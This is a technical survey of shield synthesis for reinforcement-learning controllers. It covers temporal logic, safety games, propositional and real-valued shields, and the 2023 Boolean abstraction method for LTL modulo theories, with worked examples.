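# Shields for learned models from temporal logic with arithmetic: LTL modulo theories

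## Learned controllers, temporal specifications and the synthesis game

A shield is a software component that sits between an untrusted controller and its environment. At every step it checks the controller's proposed output against a formal specification and, if the output violates the specification, replaces it with one that satisfies it. An algorithm computes the shield from the specification. For most of their history, shields have been specified in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe how true-or-false facts may follow one another in time. LTL modulo theories extends LTL so that these facts can be constraints on numbers, such as y ≤ x, which lets an engineer write rules about speeds or distances directly. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, presented what was to their knowledge the first method for building shields from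 such specifications.

### Why a trained controller needs a check

The controllers come mostly from reinforcement learning. An agent tries out actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many episodes learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns a high expected reward. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. This training does not ensure that the policy meets a given requirement in every situation. Engineers can penalize unsafe actions, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that penalties give no guarantee, because an agent that has finished exploring and picks the best action it knows may still pick an unsafe one. Small disturbances of the input, from sensor noise or an attacker, can also make an otherwise excellent network react unexpectedly.

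A high average reward does not show that a policy is safe. *VESPA* (2026) took six policies with near-maximal average reward on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright, and tried to prove each one safe over 200 steps. The proof failed for all six. Average reward is computed over sampled starting positions, so many good episodes can hide the few positions from which the pole falls. A failed proof is weaker evidence than an observed crash, because the verifier over-approximates what the system can do. The policies were decision trees and tree ensembles, not neural networks, but the problem with averages applies to any policy judged by its mean score. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes more generally that testing alone cannot rule out such unsafe behaviour.

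One remedy is to verify the finished network by proving before deployment that it never breaks the rule. Shielding instead leaves the network unchanged and corrects its outputs while it runs. Rodríguez and colleagues list several advantages of this approach. A shield needs no access to the network's weights, only to its inputs and outputs. The algorithm that builds the shield doesn't use the network, so one shield can serve many variants of a network and remains valid after retraining. Shielding also usually takes less computation than network verification. Most shields in this literature are post-shields, which check each action after the controller chooses it and change it only if it is unsafe.

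The guarantee is relative to what the engineers wrote down. If their model of the environment leaves out something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misclassifies an object. Even if a shield keeps the agent out of every state marked "collision", it cannot ensure that the marking is right.

### Linear temporal logic

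LTL treats time as an infinite sequence of steps, and each proposition is either true or false at each step. A trace is the infinite record of these values. For example, we can describe a robot with three propositions: *left* (it turns left), *lamp* (its warning lamp is on) and *docked* (it is in its charging station). In one trace, the robot turns left only at steps 0 and 2, has its lamp on at steps 0, 1 and 2, and stays docked from step 3 onward.

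- "Next *left*" is true at a step if *left* is true one step later. On this trace it holds at step 1 and fails at step 0.
- "*Lamp* until *docked*" is true if the robot docks now or at some later step and the lamp is on at every step before that. It holds at step 0. It would fail if the lamp went out at step 1, and it would also fail if the robot never docked.
- "Always (*left* → next not *left*)" is true if the part in brackets holds now and at every later step. It holds here, because no left turn directly follows another.

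A formula in the full language is "true", a proposition, or built from smaller formulas using "or", "not", "next" and "until". "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Logicians usually write ○ for next, U for until and □ for always.

The rule about left turns is a safety property, because every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. Here that prefix ends with the second of two consecutive left turns. Deadlines are also safety properties. "Every request gets an answer within five time units" is violated as soon as a request is still unanswered at the sixth. "The robot eventually docks" is a liveness property, meaning that no finite trace can refute it, since the robot might still dock later. Another is "always (*request* → eventually *grant*)", the opening example in *An Introduction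 to First-Order Linear Temporal Logic* (Gigante, 2025). "*Lamp* until *docked*" has a part of each kind. If the lamp goes out too early, a finite trace shows the violation, but if the lamp stays on and the robot never docks, the formula is violated without any step at which the violation can be detected.

Shields mainly enforce safety properties. A shield inspects one action at a time, so it can block the action that would complete a violation. A liveness property is violated when something never happens, so there is no single action to block. A shield can still help with liveness by keeping the goal reachable. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but whether the drone arrives still depends on the agent.

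### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a system that satisfies a temporal specification however its environment behaves. The standard formulation is a game between the environment and the system. The environment controls the propositions that represent inputs, such as sensor readings or the movements of other vehicles, and the system controls those that represent outputs. In each turn, the environment picks values for its propositions, and then the system picks values for its own. The turns continue forever, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification.

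A strategy for the system is a function that takes the inputs seen so far, including the current one, and returns an output. In the notation of *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023), this is σ: (2^I)⁺ → 2^O, with I for the inputs and O for the outputs. The specification is realizable if some strategy wins against every infinite sequence of inputs.

Requiring a system to guarantee a specification whatever the environment does is much stronger than requiring that some trace satisfy it. Consider "always (*out* ↔ next *in*)", where the environment controls *in* and the system controls *out*. Many traces satisfy this formula, but no system can guarantee it, because *out* must match the next input and the environment can choose the opposite after seeing *out*.

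Deciding realizability for LTL is complete for doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. According to *SemML 2.0* (2026), this complexity long kept synthesis out of practical use, until better translations of formulas into small automata revived the approach. Tools that use such translations have won the LTL tracks of the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP since 2018. Safety specifications have a simpler structure, because the system wins by staying out of bad states forever. In such a game one of the two players always has a winning strategy, and *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) recalls the well-known fact that this player needs no memory beyond the current state of the game.

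### A strategy and a winning region

In the earlier example, the robot must never turn left twice in a row. If it turns either left or right at every step, the game needs only two states besides the one in which the robot has already broken the rule. These are *free*, where the last move was not a left turn, and *just-left*, where it was. Play starts in *free*. A right turn from either state leads to *free*. A left turn from *free* leads to *just-left*, and a left turn from *just-left* breaks the rule.

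"Always turn right" and "alternate left and right" are both winning strategies. A strategy has an output function that assigns exactly one output to each pair of state and input. The winning region instead keeps every safe output. Here it consists of both states with three moves, namely left and right from *free*, and right from *just-left*. Rodríguez and colleagues define the winning region with a transition relation that returns, for a state and an input, the set of all legal pairs of next state and output. For a safety specification, the winning region contains every winning strategy.

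Suppose a neural network controls the robot and proposes a left turn in *free*. A shield that enforced the strategy "always turn right" would replace the proposal with a right turn, although the left turn was harmless. It would do the same for every left turn, so the network would have no influence on what the robot does. A shield that checks proposals against the winning region allows the left turn and intervenes only if the network proposes another one immediately afterwards.

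An algorithm computes the winning region by working backwards from the set of bad states. It adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states outside the final set form the winning region. If the game is given as an explicit graph, the computation takes time linear in the size of the graph. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) describes synthesis as first computing the region, then extracting a single strategy from it.

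In the robot's game so far, the algorithm adds no losing states, because the robot can always turn right. Suppose the environment also has an input *blocked*, meaning that there is a wall on the right, and the specification has a second rule, "always (*blocked* → *left*)". In *just-left*, if the environment plays *blocked*, a left turn breaks the old rule and a right turn breaks the new one, so the algorithm adds *just-left* to the losing states. In *free*, the input *blocked* forces a left turn into *just-left*, so the algorithm adds *free* too. The winning region is then empty, so the specification is unrealizable and no shield for it exists. The environment wins by reporting a wall twice in a row. If the engineer knows that this cannot happen in the building and adds that as an assumption, the robot can keep both rules by turning left only when the input is *blocked*.

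Unlike a simple filter on the current action, a shield looks ahead in this way. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone on a grid. A cell that is one cell away from a building counts as dangerous, even though the drone has not hit anything there, because whichever direction the drone picks, the wind can carry it into the wall.

### Theories, literals and solvers

The robot's propositions are labels with no meaning in the logic beyond true and false. A rule about quantities needs atoms that express constraints on values, which a first-order theory makes possible. A theory fixes a domain of values and a vocabulary of constants, functions and relations, along with their meanings. In linear integer arithmetic, the domain is the integers, and the vocabulary includes addition and comparison but not multiplication of one variable by another. Linear real arithmetic has the same restriction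 over the real numbers, while nonlinear real arithmetic allows products of variables. A literal is an atomic constraint or its negation. In *Realizability Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez and Sánchez give 2x > −4 as a literal of the integer theory and 2x² > 1/3 as a literal of the nonlinear theory.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can reason about such constraints. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett and Tinelli, 2018) defines the problem as determining whether a first-order formula is satisfiable with respect to a logical theory. Given "y > 1 and y < 2", an SMT solver reports that no integer satisfies the formula. Over the reals, it reports that the formula is satisfiable and can return a value such as y = 1.5. In the most common design, a propositional solver chooses which literals should be true, and a specialised procedure for the theory checks whether any numbers satisfy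 those literals.

Satisfiability needs only one quantifier, because the question is whether a suitable y exists. A game needs two, because it has two players. In a single turn, the environment can defeat the system if there exists an x such that for all y, the pair fails. Suppose the environment must pick an x of at least 2 and the system must pick a y with 1 < y < x. The environment can win over the integers by picking x = 2, but not over the reals, where y = 1.5 answers every permitted x. This pattern is written ∃\*∀\*, where the stars allow any number of variables in each block. Such questions are harder than plain satisfiability, and in some theories no algorithm can answer them in general. For linear arithmetic, over the integers or the reals, an algorithm exists. Rodríguez and Sánchez require only that a theory be decidable for questions of this pattern.

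### The fetch-free fragment

LTL modulo theories, in its basic form, is LTL with literals in place of propositions. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, call this form "fetch-less", because it lacks the fetch operator, which retrieves the value a variable had one step earlier. With l standing for any literal of the chosen theory, the syntax is:

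φ ::= true | l | φ or φ | not φ | next φ | φ until φ

A trace is now an infinite sequence of assignments, each of which gives every variable a value from the domain. A literal is true at a step if the values at that step make it true according to the theory. The rest of the definition is the same as in LTL. In the synthesis game, the variables are still divided between the environment, which chooses values for x, and the system, which then chooses values for y.

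Rodríguez and Sánchez work with a specification that has two rules, both under "always":

- if x < 2, then next y > 1;
- if x ≥ 2, then y < x.

In a trace that begins with x = 0, y = 5 and continues with x = 3, y = 2, the literal x < 2 is true at step 0, so the first rule requires y > 1 at step 1. This holds because y is 2 at that step. The second rule requires nothing at step 0. At step 1 it requires y < 3, which also holds.

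Whether the system can satisfy both rules forever depends on the theory. Over the integers, the environment wins in two moves. It plays x = 0, which requires the system's next y to be greater than 1, and then x = 2, which requires that same y to be less than 2, and no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2. Over the reals, the system wins by always playing y = 1.5. If the second rule requires y ≤ x instead of y < x, the specification is also realizable over the integers, because the system can win by always playing y = 2.

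In this fragment, only truth values can pass from one time step to the next. The first rule, for example, passes on only whether x < 2 held. A controller can store whether x was odd at the previous step, but not the value of x. The fragment therefore cannot directly express a requirement that the next y exceed the present x, or that a velocity change by at most 30 units per step. Such comparisons need the fetch operator, which makes realizability undecidable in general. Without fetch, realizability is decidable if the theory meets the ∃\*∀\* condition.

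It is not obvious that such an algorithm exists. The backward computation could go through the states of the robot's game one by one, but a game over the integers has no finite list of positions to go through, because the environment has infinitely many moves at every turn and the system has infinitely many responses to each.

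## Propositional shields from 2015 and the first real-valued shield of 2019

The first shields did not have to handle infinitely many moves, because all their inputs and outputs were propositions and their games were finite. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues designed them for hardware circuits in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). A circuit can be too complex to verify, or a supplier may deliver it without its source code. A shield needs a specification of only the few critical properties, whereas synthesizing a correct circuit from scratch would require a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the circuit is to build.

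### Correcting a faulty design

Their main example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller receives a signal when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield must enforce three rules:

- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

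A shield can enforce the first two rules with a fixed table of corrections, because each concerns a single step. The third depends on the previous step, so the shield needs memory. The algorithm represents all three rules as an automaton with three safe states: *highway* and *farm*, named after the road that has the green light, and *both-red*. At each step the automaton reads the emergency signal and the two lights. It then moves to the matching state, or to an error state if the combination breaks a rule.

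A shield that permanently showed red on both roads would satisfy every rule but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimal deviation: the shield may change the design's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. The design probably has useful properties that the specification omits, and unnecessary changes could destroy them. In their general definition, the distance between the design's outputs and the shield's outputs must not exceed the severity of the design's violations. If the design violates nothing, the severity is zero and the shield must not change its outputs.

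Deciding how to continue after a correction is the hard part. Suppose the farm road has the green light and the design turns both lights green. The shield can legally change this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both, but it also needs a state from which to check the design's next output. If the design next gives the highway the green light, that output breaks a rule from *farm* but is legal from *both-red*. The algorithm therefore keeps a set of possible states, here *farm* and *both-red*, and drops those from which a later output would be illegal. It counts a second violation only if the new output is illegal from every state in the set.

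A violation counts from the moment the design leaves the winning region, even if no rule is broken yet. If the shield waited longer, it might be too late to prevent an error, because the shield can change outputs but not inputs, and outside the winning region the inputs alone may be enough to force one.

Each violation starts a recovery period of at most k steps, including the step of the violation. The shield's outputs may differ from the design's only during such a period. If the design commits another violation before the period ends, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations from the design. These requirements define a safety game in which the opponent chooses the circuit's inputs and the design's outputs, and the shield responds with corrected outputs. The shield loses if the corrected outputs break a rule or differ from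 the design's outputs outside a recovery period. The algorithm starts with k = 1 and adds one whenever the shield has no winning strategy.

For some specifications no k is large enough. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two outputs, where the design must produce either "o₁ and not o₂" at every step or "not o₁" at every step. If the design starts with both outputs true, the shield has to commit to one of the two patterns. The design can then follow the other pattern forever, so the shield keeps deviating from it endlessly after a single violation.

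Bloem and colleagues tested the traffic-light shield by planting two bugs in a controller. One made the green light jump directly from the farm road to the highway in a rare situation. The shield showed red on both roads for one step and then let the highway's green light through, since it had become legal. Keeping the farm road green for that step would also have been legal, but it would have forced a second correction one step later, which a shield with k = 1 is not allowed to make.

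Tracking sets of states makes the computation slow. If the engineer knows nothing in advance about which properties the design satisfies, the time bound is O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |R|²), where |R| is the number of states in the automaton for the rules. The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to compute. Bloem and colleagues also tried nine sets of properties for a bus arbiter, a circuit that shares one connection among several components. A set whose automaton had 12 states took 0.1 seconds, one with 18 states took 242 seconds, and three of the nine took more than an hour. They expect these long running times to matter little in practice because critical properties are usually few and simple.

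### Shields for reinforcement learning

In the 2015 game, any input may follow any output, which is too pessimistic for an agent that acts on a physical system. If the water level in a tank were a free input, the level could be zero at the first step, and no shield could enforce "the tank never runs dry". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds an abstraction of the environment, a finite automaton that reads the agent's actions together with coarse observations. The automaton must permit every sequence that the real environment can produce, and it may permit others. The abstraction can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

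They illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and whenever the agent switches the valve, the new setting must last at least three seconds.

The algorithm combines the automaton for these rules with the abstraction into a safety game. In each turn, the environment chooses an observation and the system chooses an action. If the observations contradict the abstraction, the system wins immediately, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time, which would raise the level from 93 to 99. The shield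 also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed. Both thresholds come from the backward computation of the winning region, not from the specification.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield is the post-shield of the previous section. Both use the same winning region and are minimally interfering, which means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a risk of violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

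The post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished training. When the shield replaces an action during training, the environment rewards the replacement rather than the action the agent chose. The agent can penalize the blocked action or credit it with the replacement's reward. Neither method guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to remain in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions from one step.

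Learning can still converge with a shield in place. Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from the current state to the next with fixed probabilities. An environment combined with a shield is also a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on these processes still converges, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing replacement actions stays constant.

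The experiments covered these tasks:

| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid with four bombs | No crashes; at most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards; the shielded agent learned faster |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path |
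| Car driving around a block, 480×480 pixels | No contact with walls | 2 s | The unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training; the shielded agent never did |
| The Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without divers while oxygen is sufficient | Not reported | Same score with and without a shield; no violations with it |
| Water tank | As above | Under 1 s | All agents reached an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

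In these tests the shields did not reduce the agents' performance, and they often made learning faster. But the conditions favoured the shields, because the abstraction was exact for both grids, and in Seaquest the shield received the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent received only images of the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of the environment. They consider this need unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the state.

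### Where propositions are enough

Traffic lights, grid moves and game controls are discrete, so propositions describe them without loss. A proposition can also represent a numerical rule's comparison of an observed quantity with a fixed threshold. The car's shield, for example, needed only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away, which a program can compute exactly from the car's position.

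In such cases the propositional approach has advantages over approaches that include arithmetic. Realizability is decidable for every LTL specification, whereas with a theory it depends on which theory is used and which operators the logic includes. The propositional approach also gives strong guarantees on finite models. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe a classical shield as both safe and maximally permissive. It keeps the system out of bad states for ever, and it never blocks an agent that already satisfies the specification. They prove that no shield can have both properties if the requirement is only that the probability of a bad state stay below a bound. In random environments, however, a classical shield may block most actions, because it blocks every action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability.

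Software for finite models has also become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a workflow for grid worlds that fits into an ordinary Python training script. A single function call generates the model of the environment, so the user does not have to write or inspect it. The program then computes the shield once, before training. These shields bound the probability of reaching a bad state and do not enforce LTL formulas, but like the propositional shields, they depend on a finite model that a program can generate and solve.

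### Where propositions stop

Difficulties begin when several literals constrain the same number. Rodríguez and colleagues use a specification over the integers with two rules, both under "always":

- if x < 10, then next y ≥ 10;
- if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x.

The environment controls x and the system controls y. The specification is realizable, because the system can always play y = 10. To feed it to a propositional tool, an engineer might replace "y ≥ 10" by a proposition p and "y ≤ x" by a proposition q, both under the system's control. The tool then treats p and q as independent and assumes that the system can always choose any of the four combinations. The integers do not allow this:

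| Input | p and q | p and not q | q and not p | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | impossible | y ≥ 10 | y ≤ x | x < y ≤ 9 |
| x = 9 | impossible | y ≥ 10 | y ≤ 9 | impossible |
| x ≥ 10 | 10 ≤ y ≤ x | y > x | y ≤ 9 | impossible |

Suppose the last input was x = 3, the current input is x = 7 and the agent proposes y = 5. The first rule now requires y ≥ 10, so p must be true, but y = 5 makes it false. The proposition q is true because 5 ≤ 7, and no rule restricts it at this step. A propositional shield that limits its interference by changing as few propositions as possible will switch p to true and leave q true, which requires a number that is at least 10 and at most 7. No such number exists, so a correct shield has to change both propositions and output, for example, y = 10.

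Free propositions can also make a specification seem realizable when no shield exists for it. In the integer version of Rodríguez and Sánchez's specification from the previous section, the environment wins by forcing the system to find an integer y with 1 < y < 2. If free propositions replace "y > 1" and "y < x", the system can make both true at every step. A propositional tool would therefore report that the specification is realizable and build a shield, which would fail the first time the environment played x = 0 followed by x = 2.

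An engineer could add the missing dependencies by hand, for example "if x < 10, then not both p and q". But with n literals there are 2ⁿ combinations to check, and as the rows for 8 and 9 show, the answer can change at an input value that isn't in the specification. An algorithm from 2023 derives these dependencies automatically.

### Cells in place of numbers

The usual workaround was manual discretization, which Rodríguez and colleagues say all the classical approaches require. The engineer divides each variable's range into cells and introduces propositions that record which cell the value lies in. Impossible combinations for a single variable are easy to exclude because every value lies in exactly one cell, but the method can require many cells.

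The water tank game has 600 states, six for each litre of capacity, plus two special states in which the outcome is already settled. Two such tanks with independent rules could have separate shields, but a rule that connected them, such as "the levels never differ by more than 10 litres", would require a joint game with about 600 × 600 = 360,000 states. A third connected tank would increase this to 216 million. With n variables and m cells for each, there are mⁿ combinations, so halving the width of every cell with four variables multiplies the number of combinations by 16. Binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of large sets of states that Bloem and colleagues already used, can postpone the problem, but in the worst case they grow as well.

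Adding cells does not remove the errors at their borders. A finite grid can represent a comparison with a constant exactly, because the engineer can put a border at the constant. But no finite grid can represent y ≤ x exactly if x can take infinitely many values, because two of those values, a < b, must share a cell. When y = b, the comparison is false for x = a and true for x = b, but the propositions are the same in both cases.

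If a bounded range is divided into cells of width 1, the shield cannot distinguish x = 3.2, y = 3.7 from x = 3.7, y = 3.2, although only the second pair satisfies the rule. It must either block both or allow a violation. With 100 cells per variable, only 100 of the 10,000 pairs of cells are ambiguous in this way, but if x is a speed limit and y is a vehicle's speed, a good driver will spend much of the time in those cells.

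Cell borders also make predictions less accurate. Suppose a tank loses exactly 0.1 litres per step and the cells are one litre wide. A level between 50 and 51 litres may or may not drop into the next cell during a step, so a sound abstraction has to permit both outcomes. The abstraction records only the cell, so the same uncertainty recurs at every step. Over ten steps it permits a fall of ten cells, to a level between 40 and 41 litres, although the real tank loses only one litre. A shield built on this abstraction would intervene far too early. If the engineer left out the transitions across borders to avoid this, the abstraction would no longer cover the real tank's behaviour and the safety guarantee would be lost.

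### Real-valued signals

*Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) kept the propositional game and removed impossible combinations before solving it. Its specifications come from signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals and constraints on real-valued signals to the operators of LTL. The running example is an engine controller whose output μ is the relative error of the air-fuel ratio. The rules require |μ| < 0.2 while the engine is in power mode and |μ| < 0.02 some time after it has returned to normal mode.

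A propositional shield for these rules fails as described above. If the error μ is 0.3 when it should be below 0.02, both constraints are false. The shield makes the second true and leaves the first false, which would require μ to be both at least 0.2 and below 0.02. Wu and colleagues considered blocking such impossible combinations at runtime and having the shield try again. They rejected the idea because a shield has to produce its output within the same clock cycle, and there is no way to predict how many attempts it will need.

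Their algorithm therefore does the work at design time. It replaces each constraint with a proposition and computes the winning region of the propositional game as before. It then adds two automata to the game. The feasibility automaton marks combinations of corrected outputs that no real numbers satisfy, such as |μ| ≥ 0.2 together with |μ| < 0.02, and the shield loses if it produces one. The relaxation automaton marks combinations of inputs and original outputs that can never reach the shield, either because the constraints contradict each other or because a physical law excludes them. For example, a deadline that has passed cannot lie in the future again. The shield need not handle these cases, which gives it more freedom elsewhere. The algorithm then solves the game again, which yields a shield whose every output has a solution in real numbers.

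The algorithm finds the contradictions with a linear programming solver, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. It can avoid trying every combination in two ways. It can put constraints that share no variables into separate groups, and when a combination fails, the solver isolates a minimal contradictory part, which rules out all other combinations that contain it.

While the system runs, the shield translates the current numbers into propositions and applies the propositional strategy. If the strategy makes no change, the shield outputs the original numbers. Otherwise it must find new numbers that satisfy the constraints. If the constraint is |μ| < 0.2, a solver may return 0 at one step and −0.19 at the next, and such jumps may be unacceptable in a real engine. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for the allowed value closest to the average of the last few values. To save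 time, the shield first extrapolates a value from recent ones by regression and checks it against the constraints. It calls the solver only if the check fails.

They tested 13 specifications from seven applications, including cruise control, quadrotors and insulin dosing. Computing a shield took at most 1.15 seconds. The largest shield, which combined two driving rules, had 164 states, and the second largest, which combined five engine rules, had 158. The propositional step took less than a microsecond, and a numerical correction took between 0.16 and 0.43 milliseconds. Extrapolation was slower than the solver in four of the 13 cases. Rodríguez and colleagues later reported shorter times for their own shields on the same specifications.

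Wu and colleagues tested the shields in two simulations. In the engine simulation, the five-rule shield kept μ within its limits through all changes of mode by correcting the signal that other components receive. The air-fuel ratio in the engine itself still overshot. Wu and colleagues say that the shield does not repair the faulty system and only keeps its outputs from doing harm elsewhere. In the second simulation, a car travelling at 2 metres per second approached an intersection that another vehicle was crossing. The rules required the car to stop for at least two seconds if the other vehicle came too close. One second after the car should have begun to stop, the experimenters injected an error that made it accelerate. The shield prevented a collision by making the car wait until the other vehicle had passed. This simulation covered one scenario with one injected error, so it demonstrates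 the mechanism but does not measure its reliability.

The method works only for linear arithmetic over the real numbers, because linear programming cannot handle rules that multiply two variables or rules about whole numbers. For example, the feasibility automaton accepts "y > 1 and y < 2", but no whole number satisfies this rule, so a system that counts vehicles or packets could not follow it.

The method also has trouble with constraints that link inputs and outputs, such as y ≤ x, which Wu and colleagues regard as rare. For these cases an SMT solver checks whether every input has an output that satisfies the combination, and if the check fails, the game excludes the combination. Applied as written, this check is too strict for the two rules with the threshold 10. It fails for "y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x" because no y satisfies both constraints when x = 7, but the system needs this combination whenever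 an input below 10 precedes an input of at least 10. Without it the game has no winning strategy and the algorithm returns no shield, even though a system that always outputs y = 10 would satisfy both rules. Restricting the check to inputs with x ≥ 10 would fix this example, but a general method has to determine automatically which combinations the system can satisfy for which inputs.

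## The 2023 reduction of arithmetic specifications to Boolean ones

In *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) showed how to determine automatically which combinations of literals the system can produce for which inputs. Their method, called Boolean abstraction, translates a specification from the fetch-free fragment into a propositional one that is realizable exactly when the original is. An ordinary LTL synthesis tool can then solve the translated specification, even if it doesn't support arithmetic.

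In each turn, both players have infinitely many numbers to choose from, but the specification depends on these numbers only through the truth values of its literals. With three literals, there are at most eight combinations of truth values. An input therefore matters only through the set of combinations it leaves available to the system, and there are finitely many such sets.

### Choices and reactions

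The specification with the threshold 10 from the previous section serves as the example. Its variables are integers, and both rules stand under "always":

- if x ≤ 9, then next y ≥ 10;
- if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x.

The translation first replaces each literal with a fresh proposition. Let *low* stand for x ≤ 9 and, as before, p for y ≥ 10 and q for y ≤ x. Since x ≥ 10 is the negation of x ≤ 9, it becomes "not *low*". The rules are now "always (*low* → next p)" and "always (not *low* → q)". The system controls all three propositions, even though the environment alone determines whether x ≤ 9. This gives the system too much power, so a further constraint will limit it.

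A choice assigns true or false to every literal. For a choice c, let f_c(x, y) be the conjunction of the literals that c makes true and the negations of those that it makes false. An input x allows c if the system can answer with a number that produces exactly these truth values:

∃y f_c(x, y)

Rodríguez and Sánchez call this formula the potential of c. Its only free variable is x, so it describes a set of inputs. For the choice that makes x ≤ 9 true and the other two literals false, the potential requires an integer y with x < y ≤ 9, which exists exactly when x ≤ 8. Quantifier elimination algorithms, such as Cooper's for linear integer arithmetic and Tarski's for the reals, can derive such conditions.

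| Choice | x ≤ 9 | y ≥ 10 | y ≤ x | Outputs that produce it | Inputs that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | true | true | true | none | none |
| c₁ | true | true | false | y ≥ 10 | x ≤ 9 |
| c₂ | true | false | true | y ≤ x | x ≤ 9 |
| c₃ | true | false | false | x < y ≤ 9 | x ≤ 8 |
| c₄ | false | true | true | 10 ≤ y ≤ x | x ≥ 10 |
| c₅ | false | true | false | y > x | x ≥ 10 |
| c₆ | false | false | true | y ≤ 9 | x ≥ 10 |
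| c₇ | false | false | false | none | none |

A reaction is the set of choices that an input leaves open to the system. Any set r of choices is a candidate, and its characteristic formula states which inputs it fits:

F_r(x) = ⋀_{c ∈ r} ∃y f_c(x, y) ∧ ⋀_{c ∉ r} ∀y ¬f_c(x, y)

The first part requires x to allow every choice in r, and the second requires x to allow no others. A candidate is a valid reaction if at least one x satisfies its formula. Eight choices have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, so there are 256 candidates.

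For r = {c₁, c₂}, according to the table, x allows c₁ and c₂ only if x ≤ 9, and rules out c₃ only if x ≥ 9. The remaining conditions add nothing new, so the formula is equivalent to x = 9. Similarly, {c₁, c₂, c₃} is the reaction for x ≤ 8, and {c₄, c₅, c₆} for x ≥ 10. Every integer falls into one of these three classes, and no input satisfies the formulas of two reactions, so the other 253 candidates are invalid. The 2024 shield paper by Rodríguez and colleagues uses the same example, but as printed it gives x < 10 instead of x = 9 and misstates two of the choices.

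The input 9 has its own class because no integer lies strictly between 9 and 10. If x and y are real numbers and the first rule's condition is x < 10, some number always lies between x and 10, so only two reactions remain. The classes do not have to be intervals. With the single literal x = 2y over the integers, the system can make the literal true or false when x is even, but only false when x is odd. Over the reals, it can make the literal true or false for every x.

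### The added constraint and the winning region

For each valid reaction, the translation introduces a proposition that the environment controls. In the example these are *less* for x ≤ 8, *nine* for x = 9 and *more* for x ≥ 10. The environment must make exactly one of them true at every step. The added constraint then limits the system to the choices in the corresponding reaction:

- *less* → *low* and not both p and q;
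- *nine* → *low* and exactly one of p and q;
- *more* → not *low* and at least one of p and q.

In general, the translated specification is

φ_B = φ[lᵢ ← sᵢ] ∧ □(A → φ_extra)

Here φ[lᵢ ← sᵢ] is the original formula with a proposition sᵢ in place of each literal lᵢ. The assumption A is that the environment picks exactly one reaction, and φ_extra is the list of limits. The constraint also fixes *low*, so the system can no longer influence it. The environment's propositions can be numbered in binary, so three reactions need only two bits and a thousand need ten.

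A propositional tool can now compute the winning region. Between steps, it only has to track whether the last input was at most 9, so the game has two states besides the one in which a rule is already broken. In *free*, where play starts, the system has no obligation from the previous step. In *bound*, the last input was at most 9, so y must now be at least 10.

| State | Input | Legal choices | In numbers | Next state |
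|---|---|---|---|---|
| *free* | x ≤ 8 | c₁, c₂, c₃ | any y | *bound* |
| *free* | x = 9 | c₁, c₂ | any y | *bound* |
| *free* | x ≥ 10 | c₄, c₆ | y ≤ x | *free* |
| *bound* | x ≤ 8 | c₁ | y ≥ 10 | *bound* |
| *bound* | x = 9 | c₁ | y ≥ 10 | *bound* |
| *bound* | x ≥ 10 | c₄ | 10 ≤ y ≤ x | *free* |

Each row contains at least one legal choice, so the backward computation finds no losing state and the winning region consists of both states.

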